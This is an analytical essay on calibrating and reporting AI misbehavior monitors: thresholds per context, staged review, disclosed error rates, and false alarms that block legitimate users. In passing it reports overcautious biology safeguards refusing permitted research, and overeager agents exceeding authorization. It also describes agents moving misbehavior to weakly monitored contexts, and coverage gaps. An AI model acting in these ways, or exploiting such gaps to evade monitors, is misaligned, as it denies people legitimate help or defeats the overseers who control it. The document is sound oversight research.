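| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Cost if the base rate is 0.01% | Cost if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for 0.01% | 70% | 0.1% | 4,000 | 300,000 |
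| Compromise | 93% | 1.7% | 18,000 | 85,000 |
| Best for 1% | 96% | 3.6% | 36,000 | 71,000 |

Assuming the highest plausible rate minimizes the worst-case cost, at 71,000, but if misbehavior is rare, the operator pays nine times as much as necessary. The compromise minimizes regret, the extra cost of not knowing the base rate, which is at most about 14,000 at either end of the range. Assuming the lowest rate is by far the most dangerous choice, because it could cost an extra 229,000.

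Flores and colleagues choose between classifiers when the future base rate is unknown by averaging each one's cost-weighted performance over a bounded range of base rates. They also note that scores don't need to be calibrated everywhere. If the base rate and cost ratio are known, the scores only need to show correctly whether a case's risk is above or below the threshold. If the base rate is uncertain, the scores need to be calibrated across the range of thresholds it might imply. Reviewers then have less labeling to do, because they can concentrate on cases in that range.

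An operator can set an equal FPR across contexts without knowing their base rates, so it is a reasonable starting point for a new context. The operator can switch to a cost-based threshold once a labeled sample has narrowed the range of plausible base rates.

### A minimum true-positive rate in every context

The cost rule treats each context's base rate as fixed. But people who misuse AI can choose which service to use, and an agent trying to misbehave may be able to choose when to act. If detection is much weaker in one context, misbehavior may shift there. The single threshold creates an incentive to shift from A to C, because its TPR is 98% in A and 46% in C.

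If 200 of A's 20,000 cases of misbehavior moved to C, the base rate in C would rise to 0.021%, and the best threshold there would give a TPR of 77%. An operator that recalibrated instantly would switch to that threshold and miss about 49 of the 210 cases in C. But an operator discovers such a shift mainly through the cases it catches, and with the old threshold it would miss about 114 of them, more than half.

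A minimum TPR reduces this risk but adds false alarms, and the operator can calculate how many. In C, a minimum of 80% raises the FPR from 0.01% to 0.28%. The monitor would catch three or four more cases per million and raise about 2,700 more false alarms, or roughly 800 for every extra catch. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the minimum does more harm than good when nobody changes contexts. It becomes worthwhile once about 70 additional cases move into C, which is only 0.35% of the misbehavior in A.

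The minimum detection rate should be higher in contexts where misbehavior does more harm. An actor who wants to do as much damage as possible cares about the harm multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. The operator can limit that product to 20 by allowing a miss rate of 20% where a miss does 100 units of harm and only 2% where it does 1,000. A context doesn't need a minimum if misbehaving users or agents can't reach it from elsewhere, as with an isolated internal tool that has a fixed set of tasks.

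The TPR depends on coverage as well as the threshold, because a monitor can't catch misbehavior in traffic it never scans. According to rud.is, Anthropic's August report described scanning all internal traffic from some common agent software, 25% or 0.2% of traffic from other types of agent activity, and 0.02% of the remaining traffic. A monitor that scanned a random 0.02% of traffic, with a TPR of 90% on what it scanned, would catch about one case of misbehavior in 5,600. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later expansion of its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Where coverage is very low, scanning more traffic will usually raise the TPR much more than lowering the threshold.

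The operator also has to apply the minimum to each context separately, because a monitor can meet it overall and still miss it in one context. With the single probability threshold, the monitor catches 97% of all misbehavior in A, B and C combined, but less than half of the misbehavior in C. Gao similarly points out that a limit on the average false alarm rate does not limit the rate in the worst group, so an operator may need a limit for the worst group or a different limit for each group.

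*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) found this problem within single agent actions. A payment, for example, has several fields, and an attacker who changes the recipient does much more harm than one who changes the accompanying message. Fields that name an action's target, such as a recipient or account, made up about 12% of all fields in the paper's data. A guarantee that at most 1% of all fields are corrupted and missed would therefore still hold if about 8% of target fields were. In one test with a 10% limit, a pooled threshold missed corruption in only 2.9% of all fields, but it missed every attack on a target field.

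Rahman and colleagues set a separate threshold and limit for each type of field. This kept corrupted target fields to at most 0.3%, but their measure of useful work fell to between 9% and 15%, compared with up to 43% for a single-threshold method that exceeded the limit. Rare types also have too little data to guarantee a tight limit. With n calibration examples, the tightest limit they can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). For login credentials, which had at most 22 examples, this limit averaged between 6.7% and 64% depending on the model, so they pooled credentials with other high-risk fields.

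Their limit would be too easy to meet in most monitoring contexts. It counts corrupted fields as a share of all fields, including those nobody attacked, so it limits the base rate times the miss rate. In B, where only 0.1% of cases are misbehavior, a monitor that never flagged anything would satisfy a 1% limit. A minimum TPR therefore has to be measured only on cases of misbehavior.

An operator can check such a minimum with few examples. By the formula Gao uses for false alarms, 29 independent cases of misbehavior are enough to set a threshold with a TPR of at least 90%, with 95% confidence. But the guarantee covers only misbehavior like those 29 cases, and people who adapt to a monitor will produce other kinds, so the operator should treat the result as an upper estimate and update the examples often.

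### Which rules the fairness arguments support

Fairness isn't a concern for most internal agents, so the operator can use cost-based thresholds with a minimum TPR. In public services, an operator could justify wrong flags to users more easily under some threshold rules than under others.

Corbett-Davies and Goel, as well as Long, support using a single probability threshold as long as the scores are accurate and errors are equally harmful everywhere. The innocent person's complaint against it is strongest in contexts like A, where the operator flags people whose own conduct points slightly toward innocence. An operator could prevent such flags by requiring that a transcript's contents not lower the odds of misbehavior. In A, this would spare about 18,000 benign cases per million and miss about 260 more cases of misbehavior, raising the total harm from errors by 8%. That increase seems worth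 accepting so that the operator can tell every flagged user that something in the conversation, and not just the rate of misbehavior in their context, prompted the flag.

The innocent person's complaint supports giving the same verdict on the same conduct. Equal FPRs achieve that only if benign cases look alike in every context, which they did not in the example of general chat and security research. Equal FPRs are easier to defend when a context coincides with a disadvantaged group, such as speakers of one language, and the monitor makes more mistakes about that group because its developer collected too little data.

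Security and the protection of victims, who may be harmed through any context, are the reasons to require equal TPRs across contexts or a minimum TPR in each. Equal TPRs don't help innocent users. Hardt and colleagues' equal opportunity criterion protects people who merit the good outcome. For a monitor, those people are the benign users, so the corresponding criterion is an equal FPR.

Equal precision, Northpointe's standard for COMPAS, doesn't guarantee that the operator treats equally risky people alike, because it may require a higher threshold in one context than in another. An equal flag rate has the weakest justification because it ignores who is innocent and how much harm a miss would do. It is suitable only as a limit on workload, or as a temporary setting until the operator has enough labels to choose something better.

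## Reviewing flags in stages and limiting the harm of false alarms

The threshold rules so far assume that a single monitor gives the verdict and that every false alarm in a context does the same harm. An operator can change both by sending flags to a more expensive check before anyone acts on them and by responding more mildly when the evidence is weak.

### How a second stage raises precision

In context B (base rate 0.1%), the example monitor (TPR 90%, FPR 1%) flags 10,890 cases per million. Suppose a slower monitor with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 2% then checks only those flags:

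| | Misbehavior | Benign | Share that is misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Left after the first stage | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Left after the second stage | 855 | 200 | 81% |

Precision rises from 8.3% to 81%, while the overall TPR falls from 90% to 85.5%. The slower monitor is the weaker of the two, with a likelihood ratio of 47.5 compared with 90. If it reviewed all the traffic, its precision would be only 4.5%. It does much better as a second stage because misbehavior is 83 times as common among the flags as in the traffic.

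Staging also saves money. If the slower monitor costs 100 times as much per case as the faster one, running it on all the traffic would cost about 48 times as much as running the two stages.

The same two stages reach a precision of 99% in context A (base rate 2%) but only 4% in context C (base rate 0.001%). A third check as good as the second would raise precision in C to about 67%.

The second stage can't catch misbehavior that the first stage misses, so the operator should usually set the first threshold lower than it would for a monitor working alone. With the normal distributions from the threshold examples, raising the first stage's TPR to 98% raises its FPR to 6%. In B, the two stages together would then catch 93% of misbehavior with a precision of 44%, but the second stage would have to check about 61,000 cases instead of 10,890.

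The second stage could also review a random 1% of unflagged cases to look for misses. In B, this would nearly double its workload and find only about one miss per million cases of traffic.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

The 81% precision depends on the two stages making errors independently. If the second stage kept half of the first's false alarms, 4,995 would remain with the 855 correct flags, and precision would be 15%. Two language models that read the same transcript with similar prompts could easily share many mistakes.

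Even very different monitors can make the same mistakes if some benign cases are hard to judge. Suppose one benign case in six is hard, and the first monitor wrongly flags 5% of the hard cases and 0.2% of the easy ones. Its FPR is 1%, but hard cases make up 83% of its false alarms. If the second monitor wrongly flags 9.5% of hard cases and 0.5% of easy ones, its FPR is 2% on all benign traffic but 8% on the false alarms it receives from the first. Precision after both stages is then 52%.

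The operator therefore needs to measure the second stage's FPR on benign cases that the first stage flagged. This takes little extra work if reviewers already label a sample of flags. Giving the second stage new evidence, such as the files an agent changed, should make it less likely to repeat the first stage's mistakes.

It does less harm when both stages miss the same misbehavior. The misbehavior that reaches the second stage is then mostly obvious, so the second stage may catch more than 95% of it. The overall TPR could then be as high as the first stage's 90%.

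### OpenAI's layered system

The layered internal system that OpenAI described in October 2026 works in stages of this kind. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explains how a case moves through such a system. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more computation than the last. The investigators examine the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. Because the first stage lacks this evidence, the investigators should be less likely to repeat its mistakes.

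OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the activity it covers, though the figure varies considerably. In August, the company required this monitoring for training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, and for all tool use by GPT-6 Astra.

If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is wrong. An unresolved alert therefore leads to a pause, even if the teams think it is probably a false alarm. This makes sense if a pause does far less harm than a missed breach. If only 1% of unresolved alerts were real, pausing would still do less harm on average as long as a missed breach was more than 99 times as bad as an unnecessary pause.

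The August account doesn't give error rates for the individual stages, so readers can't tell how much each one improves precision.

### Error rates in Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published error rates for a two-stage monitor in Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier allows or blocks the agent's actions instead of prompting the user for approval. Some actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, skip the classifier.

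According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the first stage gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reads the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Cases | Source | First stage alone | Both stages |
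|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls | 10,000 | Anthropic employees' use of Claude Code | FPR 8.5% | FPR 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Sessions where an employee refused the action, or a later check flagged it | Miss rate 6.6% | Miss rate 17% |
| Synthetic data theft | 1,000 | Generated attempts to send out sensitive data, many of them disguised | Miss rate 1.8% | Miss rate 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized, for instance by using a password it happened to find.

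The second stage kept about 89% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught but only about 5% of the first stage's false alarms, even though both stages used the same model and evidence. The first stage probably raised many alarms that a little reasoning could dismiss. If one action in a thousand were overeager, as in context B, filtering at these rates would raise precision from 1.1% to 17%.

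The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. An employee or a later check also had to catch each of these actions, so the set probably contains too few subtle ones. The FPR is based on a much larger sample, but other companies' traffic may differ from that of Anthropic's employees. By default, the classifier treats only the user's current code repository as trusted, so it may raise more false alarms at a company that relies on many outside services and hasn't listed them as trusted.

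In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

False alarms are frequent enough to matter in long sessions. If they were independent, 100 benign actions checked at an FPR of 0.4% would have a 33% chance of producing at least one. But a false alarm usually only makes the agent retry. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer approach, and the system stops to ask a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no person is available, it ends the session instead, so repeated false alarms do more harm.

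### People as the final stage

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study that offers some evidence on Axelsson's suspicion that people learn to ignore alarms when most are false. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding sessions in which Claude Code asked for permission to run commands. In each session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

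The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. The decline could also be due to both tiredness and the many harmless prompts. But Anthropic found that real users also approve almost all permission prompts (97%), though they reject 39% of the plans that Claude submits for approval. People may pay more attention to a plan because it is a larger decision and comes up less often.

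These results support having people review flags after the automated stages. In B, a reviewer who received every flag from the first stage would see about eleven false alarms for each real case. If the stages err independently, only about one flag in five would be false after the second stage, and the reviewer would have about a tenth as many flags to read.

### Legitimate users blocked by misuse safeguards

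When a monitor checks users' requests, a false alarm can deny someone access to help they legitimately need. Anthropic knowingly accepted many such errors when it released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company initially blocked almost all biology queries because the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. The system sent blocked requests to Opus 5, a less capable model. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the result a "flood of false positives".

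A classifier that blocks nearly every biology question barely separates dangerous questions from harmless ones. Its precision is close to the base rate of dangerous questions among all biology questions, however serious the few real cases are. Like the bank that scored applicants only by neighborhood, it leaves out most of the evidence that could clear a particular person.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt more benign uses and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. People asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork should benefit most. The company checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or harmful ends), but it did not publish a miss rate, so it is unclear whether the classifier misses more misuse than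 before.

Professional biologists gained less because Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledges that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Legitimate work in these fields can look very much like misuse. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

*When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes how a researcher whose lab designs vaccines using viruses that infect bacteria turned to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for guidance after the Nigerian government called for vaccines against Lassa fever. The researcher reports that safeguards against biological harm can also restrict legitimate work like this. A single account can't show how often this happens, but it does show that false alarms can harm people who need the vaccine.

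Security researchers have a similar problem. Google DeepMind's probe for cyberattack requests wrongly flagged benign security requests almost ten times as often as ordinary traffic. OpenAI also chose to start conservatively in sensitive fields and adjust with experience. Its *GPT-5.6* describes classifiers that can stop an answer while the model is writing it, as part of this approach.

Sometimes the operator never learns whether a flag was right. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Anthropic cut off several users without knowing whether they intended to make a weapon. The users had evaded geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work. That behavior is stronger evidence against them than an interest in pathogens, which many innocent biologists share. But an operator that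 counted these users as confirmed misusers would overstate its monitor's precision.

### Matching the response to the evidence

Under the cost rule, an operator can act on weaker evidence if it chooses a milder response, because a false alarm then does less harm. But a milder response may also prevent less harm when the misuse is real. In the rule, the harm from a miss therefore includes only the harm that the response would have prevented.

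Suppose an operator can send a request to a weaker model or suspend the user's account:

| Response | Harm to an innocent user | Harm prevented if misuse is real | Threshold compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the request to a weaker model | 1 | 60 | 1.6% |
| Suspend the account | 100 | 100 | 50% |

If suspension is the only response available, the operator should suspend an account when the probability of misuse is above 50%. If the operator can also use the weaker model, suspension has to be better than that option too. Compared with the weaker model, suspension prevents 40 more units of harm if the user is guilty but causes 99 more if the user is innocent, so the threshold for suspension rises to 99/139, or about 71%. Between 1.6% and 71%, the operator should use the weaker model. Adding a mild response therefore protects some innocent users from suspension, although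 more people will experience some restriction.

In context B, a first-stage flag has an 8.3% chance of being right, which justifies only using the weaker model. If the two stages err independently, a flag that passes both has an 81% chance of being right, which justifies suspension. But if the second stage keeps half of the false alarms, that chance is only 15%, and the operator should not suspend anyone. In context C, a flag that passes both stages still justifies only using the weaker model, and a first-stage flag alone justifies no restriction.

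The harm from a mild response can grow with repetition, though. A student whose biology question goes to a weaker model once may hardly notice, but a virologist whose every question goes there effectively loses access to the better model. The operator's estimate of the harm to an innocent user should therefore reflect how often the response is likely to affect the same person. If the harm to virologists were 30 units per request instead of 1, the threshold for using the weaker model would rise from 1.6% to 33%.

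Milder responses help most with the complaint that innocent people in some contexts face too many false alarms, but they don't justify imposing a restriction in one context and not in another for the same conduct.

### Verified access, notice and appeals

Verification gives the monitor evidence about the person, so an innocent professional is less likely to face restrictions because of what others in the same context do. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for example, gives life science professionals access to models with more permissive biology safeguards. Supporters of a single standard of evidence can accept this arrangement, because a lower probability of misuse justifies a milder response.

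But verification can harm innocent people who can't get it. Suppose users who account for half of the benign traffic in context A become verified, and nobody engaged in misuse does. Among the unverified traffic, the base rate rises from 2% to 3.9%, and the example monitor's precision rises from 65% to 79%. An unverified researcher now looks more suspicious despite doing nothing different. Independent researchers and small laboratories may find it especially hard to prove their identity, so the operator should accept more than one kind of evidence. It also has to keep monitoring verified accounts, since someone could steal one or misuse their own.

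Appeals let users supply evidence that the monitor never had. They work like another stage of review, but users choose whether to enter it. Suppose an operator suspends the 1,055 users whose cases passed both stages in B, and 200 of them are innocent. If 60% of the innocent users appeal and reviewers reinstate 90% of those, 108 get their accounts back. If 20% of the 855 guilty users also appeal and reviewers wrongly reinstate 10% of those, about 17 guilty users get their accounts back too. The share of suspensions that are correct rises from 81% to 90%, but 92 innocent users remain suspended, 80 of whom never appealed.

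Users can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Fable 5's users can see when the system switches to another model, but when GPT-6 Astra refuses more readily because OpenAI has flagged a user as high risk, the user may not be able to tell whether the question or the flag caused the refusal. Notifying users addresses the complaint that an operator restricted them without giving a reason, though it doesn't make the decision more accurate. The operator may have to leave out details that would help people evade the monitor, but it can still tell users what it has restricted and how to appeal.

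These remedies do less for people whose language the monitor handles badly. Professional credentials don't help a Portuguese speaker whose ordinary question triggers a flag, and an appeal may fail if the reviewer doesn't read Portuguese. Better training data would address the problem more directly. In the meantime, the operator can compare how often appeals succeed in each language. A high success rate in one language suggests that more of the flags in that language are wrong, but a low rate is reassuring only if affected users know they can appeal and the reviewers understand them.

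## Comparing monitors across contexts and reporting the results

Suppose one company reports that 42% of its monitor's flags are correct, and another reports 8.3%. The first company's monitor has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 2%, and it runs in context A (base rate 2%). The second company uses the example monitor, which has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, in context B (base rate 0.1%). The second monitor is better despite its lower precision, because it catches a larger share of misbehavior and is half as likely to flag a benign case. If the companies swapped monitors, precision would rise to 65% in A and fall to 3.4% in B.

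Operators choosing between monitors and outsiders judging whether a company's oversight works both need figures that don't depend on where each monitor ran.

### Precision at a reference base rate

One fix is to restate every precision at the same base rate. Anyone who has the TPR and FPR can do this with Bayes' rule. A reader who has only a precision and its base rate can use the same odds rule that adjusts a score to a new base rate. For the first company's monitor, the odds that a flag is right are 0.714. Dividing by the old odds of misbehavior (1/49) and multiplying by the new ones (1/999) gives odds of 0.035, or a precision of 3.4%.

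*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) builds the same adjustment into precision and the measures that depend on it, by reweighting the counts of right and wrong flags to a fixed reference base rate. (The "calibration" in the title means this adjustment, not scores that match observed frequencies.)

*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek et al., 2020) suggests plotting precision against the base rate on a logarithmic scale, so that readers can find the precision at their own base rate. The paper's hypothetical classifier has a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 0.1%. Its precision would be 92% in A, 38% in B and 0.6% in context C (base rate 0.001%). It misses four times as much misbehavior as the example monitor, but reviewers in B might still prefer it because more than a third of its flags there would be correct.

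The conversion assumes that TPR and FPR stay the same in the new context, but a change in the mix of cases can change them. It also magnifies any uncertainty in the FPR. Brabec and colleagues proved that the range of possible precisions is never wider than the larger of the relative margins of error on the TPR and the FPR. If both are within 10% of their true values, precision is uncertain by at most 10 percentage points at any base rate. But if the FPR of their classifier is 0.1% give or take 0.05%, a relative margin of 50%, precision could be anywhere from 34% to 66% where about 0.15% of cases are positive. A margin of this size is realistic, because with 10,000 benign test cases, an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to just ten false alarms.

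Test sets make precision look too high partly because researchers often keep every rare positive case and discard most negative ones, which also removes most of the false alarms (*Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, 2018). Some researchers try to correct this by resampling the test set to match the base rate of real traffic, but Brabec and colleagues advise against it. They tested a model that looks for one kind of lizard in a standard collection of 50,000 images, where one image in a thousand shows it. To estimate precision at a base rate of 1%, they either kept all the images and calculated what precision would be at that rate, or randomly discarded images without the lizard until 5,000 images were left. The estimates from discarding varied widely across 30 repetitions. A developer should therefore keep every benign case and adjust for the base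 rate arithmetically.

### True-positive rates at the same false-positive rate

Lowering a monitor's threshold raises both its TPR and its FPR, so comparing two monitors fairly means setting their thresholds to give the same FPR and then comparing their TPRs.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports both the false positive rate (FPR) and the detection rate of a misuse monitor at Anthropic. After responding to a user, Claude receives a short instruction to state whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, at an FPR of 1%, the monitor flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones.

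These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. If that classifier caught 80% of all misuse, the true TPR of self-assessment could be anywhere from 62% to 82%, depending on how much of the remaining 20% it caught. Some of its apparent false alarms could also be real misuse. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. A reader can compare its 78% with another monitor's result only if both used the same reference labels.

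The comparison should use an FPR that operators would actually choose. An FPR of 1% is reasonable in A, but an operator in B who wants half of all flags to be right needs an FPR of about 0.1%, and the monitor that is best at 1% may not be the best at that rate.

### What AUROC hides

Researchers often avoid choosing an FPR by reporting AUROC, the probability that the monitor scores a random bad case higher than a random benign one. AUROC doesn't change with the base rate, because it depends only on how the monitor scores each kind of case. It equals the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, so FPRs below 0.1% get only a thousandth of the weight.

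Consider two hypothetical monitors. A *signature monitor* recognizes 60% of misbehavior by telltale signs that no benign case shares, and scores the rest no differently from benign cases. A *general monitor* tends to score all misbehavior higher. Its scores for benign cases follow a normal distribution, and its scores for misbehavior follow the same distribution shifted up by two standard deviations. The table also gives AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against TPR, which is roughly the monitor's average precision across thresholds:

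| | General monitor | Signature monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 14% | 60% |
| AUPRC where half of cases are misbehavior | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| AUPRC in A | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| AUPRC in B | 0.06 | 0.60 |

An operator in B who can tolerate an FPR of only 0.1% would catch four times as much misbehavior with the signature monitor as with the general monitor, even though the general monitor has a clearly higher AUROC. Its AUROC is higher because of its performance at thresholds where it flags far too much benign traffic to be usable.

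AUPRC reveals the problem in A and B, but it would have misled a developer who used a balanced test set. Brabec and colleagues likewise found that changing only the base rate can reverse the ranking of two classifiers on AUPRC or on the F1 score, a common average of precision and TPR. They warn that a researcher could pick whichever base rate makes a favored method win. An AUPRC therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the base rate at which it was measured.

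Neither number is enough to predict how many false alarms reviewers will face. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) makes this point about software for detecting early cancer in the esophagus, where a model with a fairly low FPR can still produce more false alarms than a clinic can handle.

### Why AUPRC can favor contexts with more misbehavior

Many researchers believe that AUPRC is simply the better measure for rare outcomes. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 publications that make this claim, and dispute it. They show how the two measures treat false alarms. Take each case of misbehavior in turn and set the threshold t at its score. Then

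AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / share flagged at t]

AUPRC divides the FPR at each threshold by the share of traffic that the monitor flags there, so an FPR at a threshold that flags 0.1% of traffic counts 100 times as much as the same FPR at a threshold that flags 10%. If a benign case scores just above a bad one and a developer corrects their order, AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, while AUPRC rises more if the pair is near the top.

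That preference causes problems when a developer pools several contexts. Calibrated scores are mostly low where misbehavior is rare, so cases from contexts like A fill the top of the ranking. McDermott and colleagues considered two groups, one of which has calibrated scores and a base rate approaching zero. They proved that the single correction that raises the pooled AUPRC most will almost certainly involve only cases from the other group.

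They then simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. In each of 25 rounds, a program made 15 random changes to the ranking and kept the one with the best overall result. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while selecting by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and made it worse in the 1% group.

McDermott and colleagues found weaker evidence in real data. They trained models on four public datasets, including COMPAS, and compared groups by race and sex. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but as the gap between base rates grew, AUPRC more strongly favored the group with more positives. These gaps were all much smaller than the fivefold gap in the simulation, while the base rates in A and B differ by a factor of 20. A developer that used AUPRC to tune one monitor on pooled traffic from A and C might therefore improve it almost entirely for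 A, even if the agents in C could do the most damage.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC where misses do serious harm, reasoning that the operator will then choose a low threshold. That advice works poorly when misbehavior is rare. Even with a miss weighted as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold that minimized weighted errors for the example monitor gave an FPR of only 0.73% in B and 0.01% in C. More than 99% of an AUROC comes from FPRs above those. Brabec and colleagues prefer AUPRC for such problems, but pooling contexts can distort it. A developer can avoid both problems by reporting TPR at two or three low FPRs, separately for each context.

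### A common case mix

Equal FPRs on paper can still be unequal tests, because some traffic is harder to judge. Suppose one developer tests a monitor on customer support traffic and another tests a rival on security traffic:

| | Tested in customer support | Tested in security |
|---|---|---|
| FPR on easy benign cases | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| FPR on hard benign cases | 5% | 3% |
| Hard cases, as a share of benign traffic | 2% | 40% |
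| FPR reported | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| FPR if 20% of benign cases were hard | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The monitor tested in security has a reported FPR four times as high as the other monitor's, even though its FPR is lower on each kind of case. Weighting both monitors' results to the same mix of cases, as in the last row, ranks them correctly, and any common mix would do so here. If each monitor were better on one kind of case, the ranking would depend on the mix chosen, so developers should also publish the rate for each kind. TPRs should be weighted and published in the same way, though the right mix for them is mostly a guess.

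### How pooling contexts reverses a ranking

Pooling contexts can put monitors in the wrong order even when they are tested on the same traffic. Suppose a developer combines a million cases from A with a million from B and compares two monitors by AUROC. The first reads every transcript and has an AUROC of 0.70 in each context, with the same distributions of scores in both. The second ignores the transcript and gives every case its context's base rate, 2% in A and 0.1% in B. Its AUROC within each context is 0.50, because every case there gets the same score. On the pooled cases, however, its AUROC is about 0.73, while the first monitor's is still 0.70, because most of the misbehavior is in A, where the second monitor gives every case the higher score.

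On the pooled traffic, the monitor that reads transcripts still has an AUROC of 0.70, but the one that ignores them now has 0.73. About 95% of the misbehavior comes from context A and half of the benign cases come from context B, so the second monitor often scores a random case of misbehavior above a random benign one merely because they come from different contexts. Its scores are also calibrated, even though it can't tell misbehavior from benign cases within either context.

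A pooled TPR is safer, since a monitor that catches more misbehavior in every context also catches more overall. But with a million cases each from A, B and C, missing all ten cases of misbehavior in C would lower a monitor's pooled TPR by only 0.05 percentage points.

### A reporting template

An operator can prevent most of these misreadings by publishing a column of figures for each context. The hypothetical report below covers a month in which the example monitor scanned a million sessions in each of contexts A, B and C. Brackets show 95% intervals.

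| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% of sessions | 95% | 25% |
| Unit and definition | Session with severe misbehavior, by a published rubric | Same | Same |
| Threshold and rule | Score of 0.90, set for an FPR of 1% | Same | Same |
| Sessions flagged | 27,800 | 10,890 | 10,009 |
| Flags reviewed | 400, at random | 3,500, at random | All |
| Precision from review | 65% (60% to 69%) | 8.3% (7.3% to 9.2%) | 0.09% |
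| FPR | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Unflagged sessions reviewed | 3,000, at random; 6 misses | 11,500, at random; 1 miss | 3,000, at random; no misses |
| Base rate | 2.0% (1.8% to 2.3%) | 0.10% (0.09% to 0.14%) | 0.0009% to 0.1% |
| TPR in live traffic | 90% (81% to 96%) | 91% (65% to 100%) | Unknown |
| TPR on 200 constructed attacks | 90% (85% to 93%) | Same | Same |
| Median time to detection | 4 hours | 1 day | 6 days |
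| Known gaps | No test cases in Portuguese | Helper agents not scanned | Training runs not scanned |

The definition comes near the top because the other figures depend on it, as Transluce's rates with and without a severity cut-off showed.

The rows on unflagged sessions show how much the operator knows about misses. In B, reviewers found one miss among the 11,500 unflagged sessions they checked, which scales to an estimated 86 misses in the month's traffic. But they could have found one by chance if the true number were anywhere from 2 to about 480, so the live TPR could be as low as 65%.

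A check of 3,000 unflagged sessions in C found no misses, but the rest could still contain up to about 990. The monitor caught nine cases, so its TPR there could be below 1%. Its TPR on the constructed attacks is 90%, but that figure applies only to attacks of that kind. If the operator published that figure without the rows above it, C would look as well monitored as A.

The monitor scans a quarter of the sessions in C. If those sessions are typical and it catches 90% of the misbehavior in them, the operator still catches only about 22% of all misbehavior there.

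Precision ranges from 65% to 0.09% across the table. It is 8.3% in every column when recalculated at a base rate of 0.1% with the TPR from the constructed attacks, so the monitor's measured error rates explain none of the difference. For monitors that send flags through several stages, the operator should report the same figures after each stage.

### What developers publish now

GovAI examined what companies disclose about offline monitoring, in which monitors and then people review an internal agent's transcripts after it has acted. It knew of disclosures only from Anthropic and OpenAI, and concluded that outsiders could not judge how effective either system was overall. Anthropic did not report how many constructed attacks reach a human reviewer, and OpenAI's comparison with employees' own flags may cover only obvious cases.

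GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures: the share of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of constructed attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time from an attack to its detection. Its fifth recommendation is to make the constructed attacks resemble real ones, because the review and escalation rates mean little otherwise.

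Together, the first three figures would show what share of misbehavior an operator acts on. If a company monitors half its traffic, 72% of attacks on that traffic reach a reviewer, and reviewers escalate three-quarters of those, the company acts on 27% of attacks. All five recommendations concern misses, so a company could score well on them while overwhelming its reviewers with benign transcripts. The template therefore also includes the number of flags and their precision.

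Later disclosures fill some of the gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic and Anthropic's report of catch rates above 80%. According to rud.is's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the scanning rates in it come close to GovAI's first recommendation.

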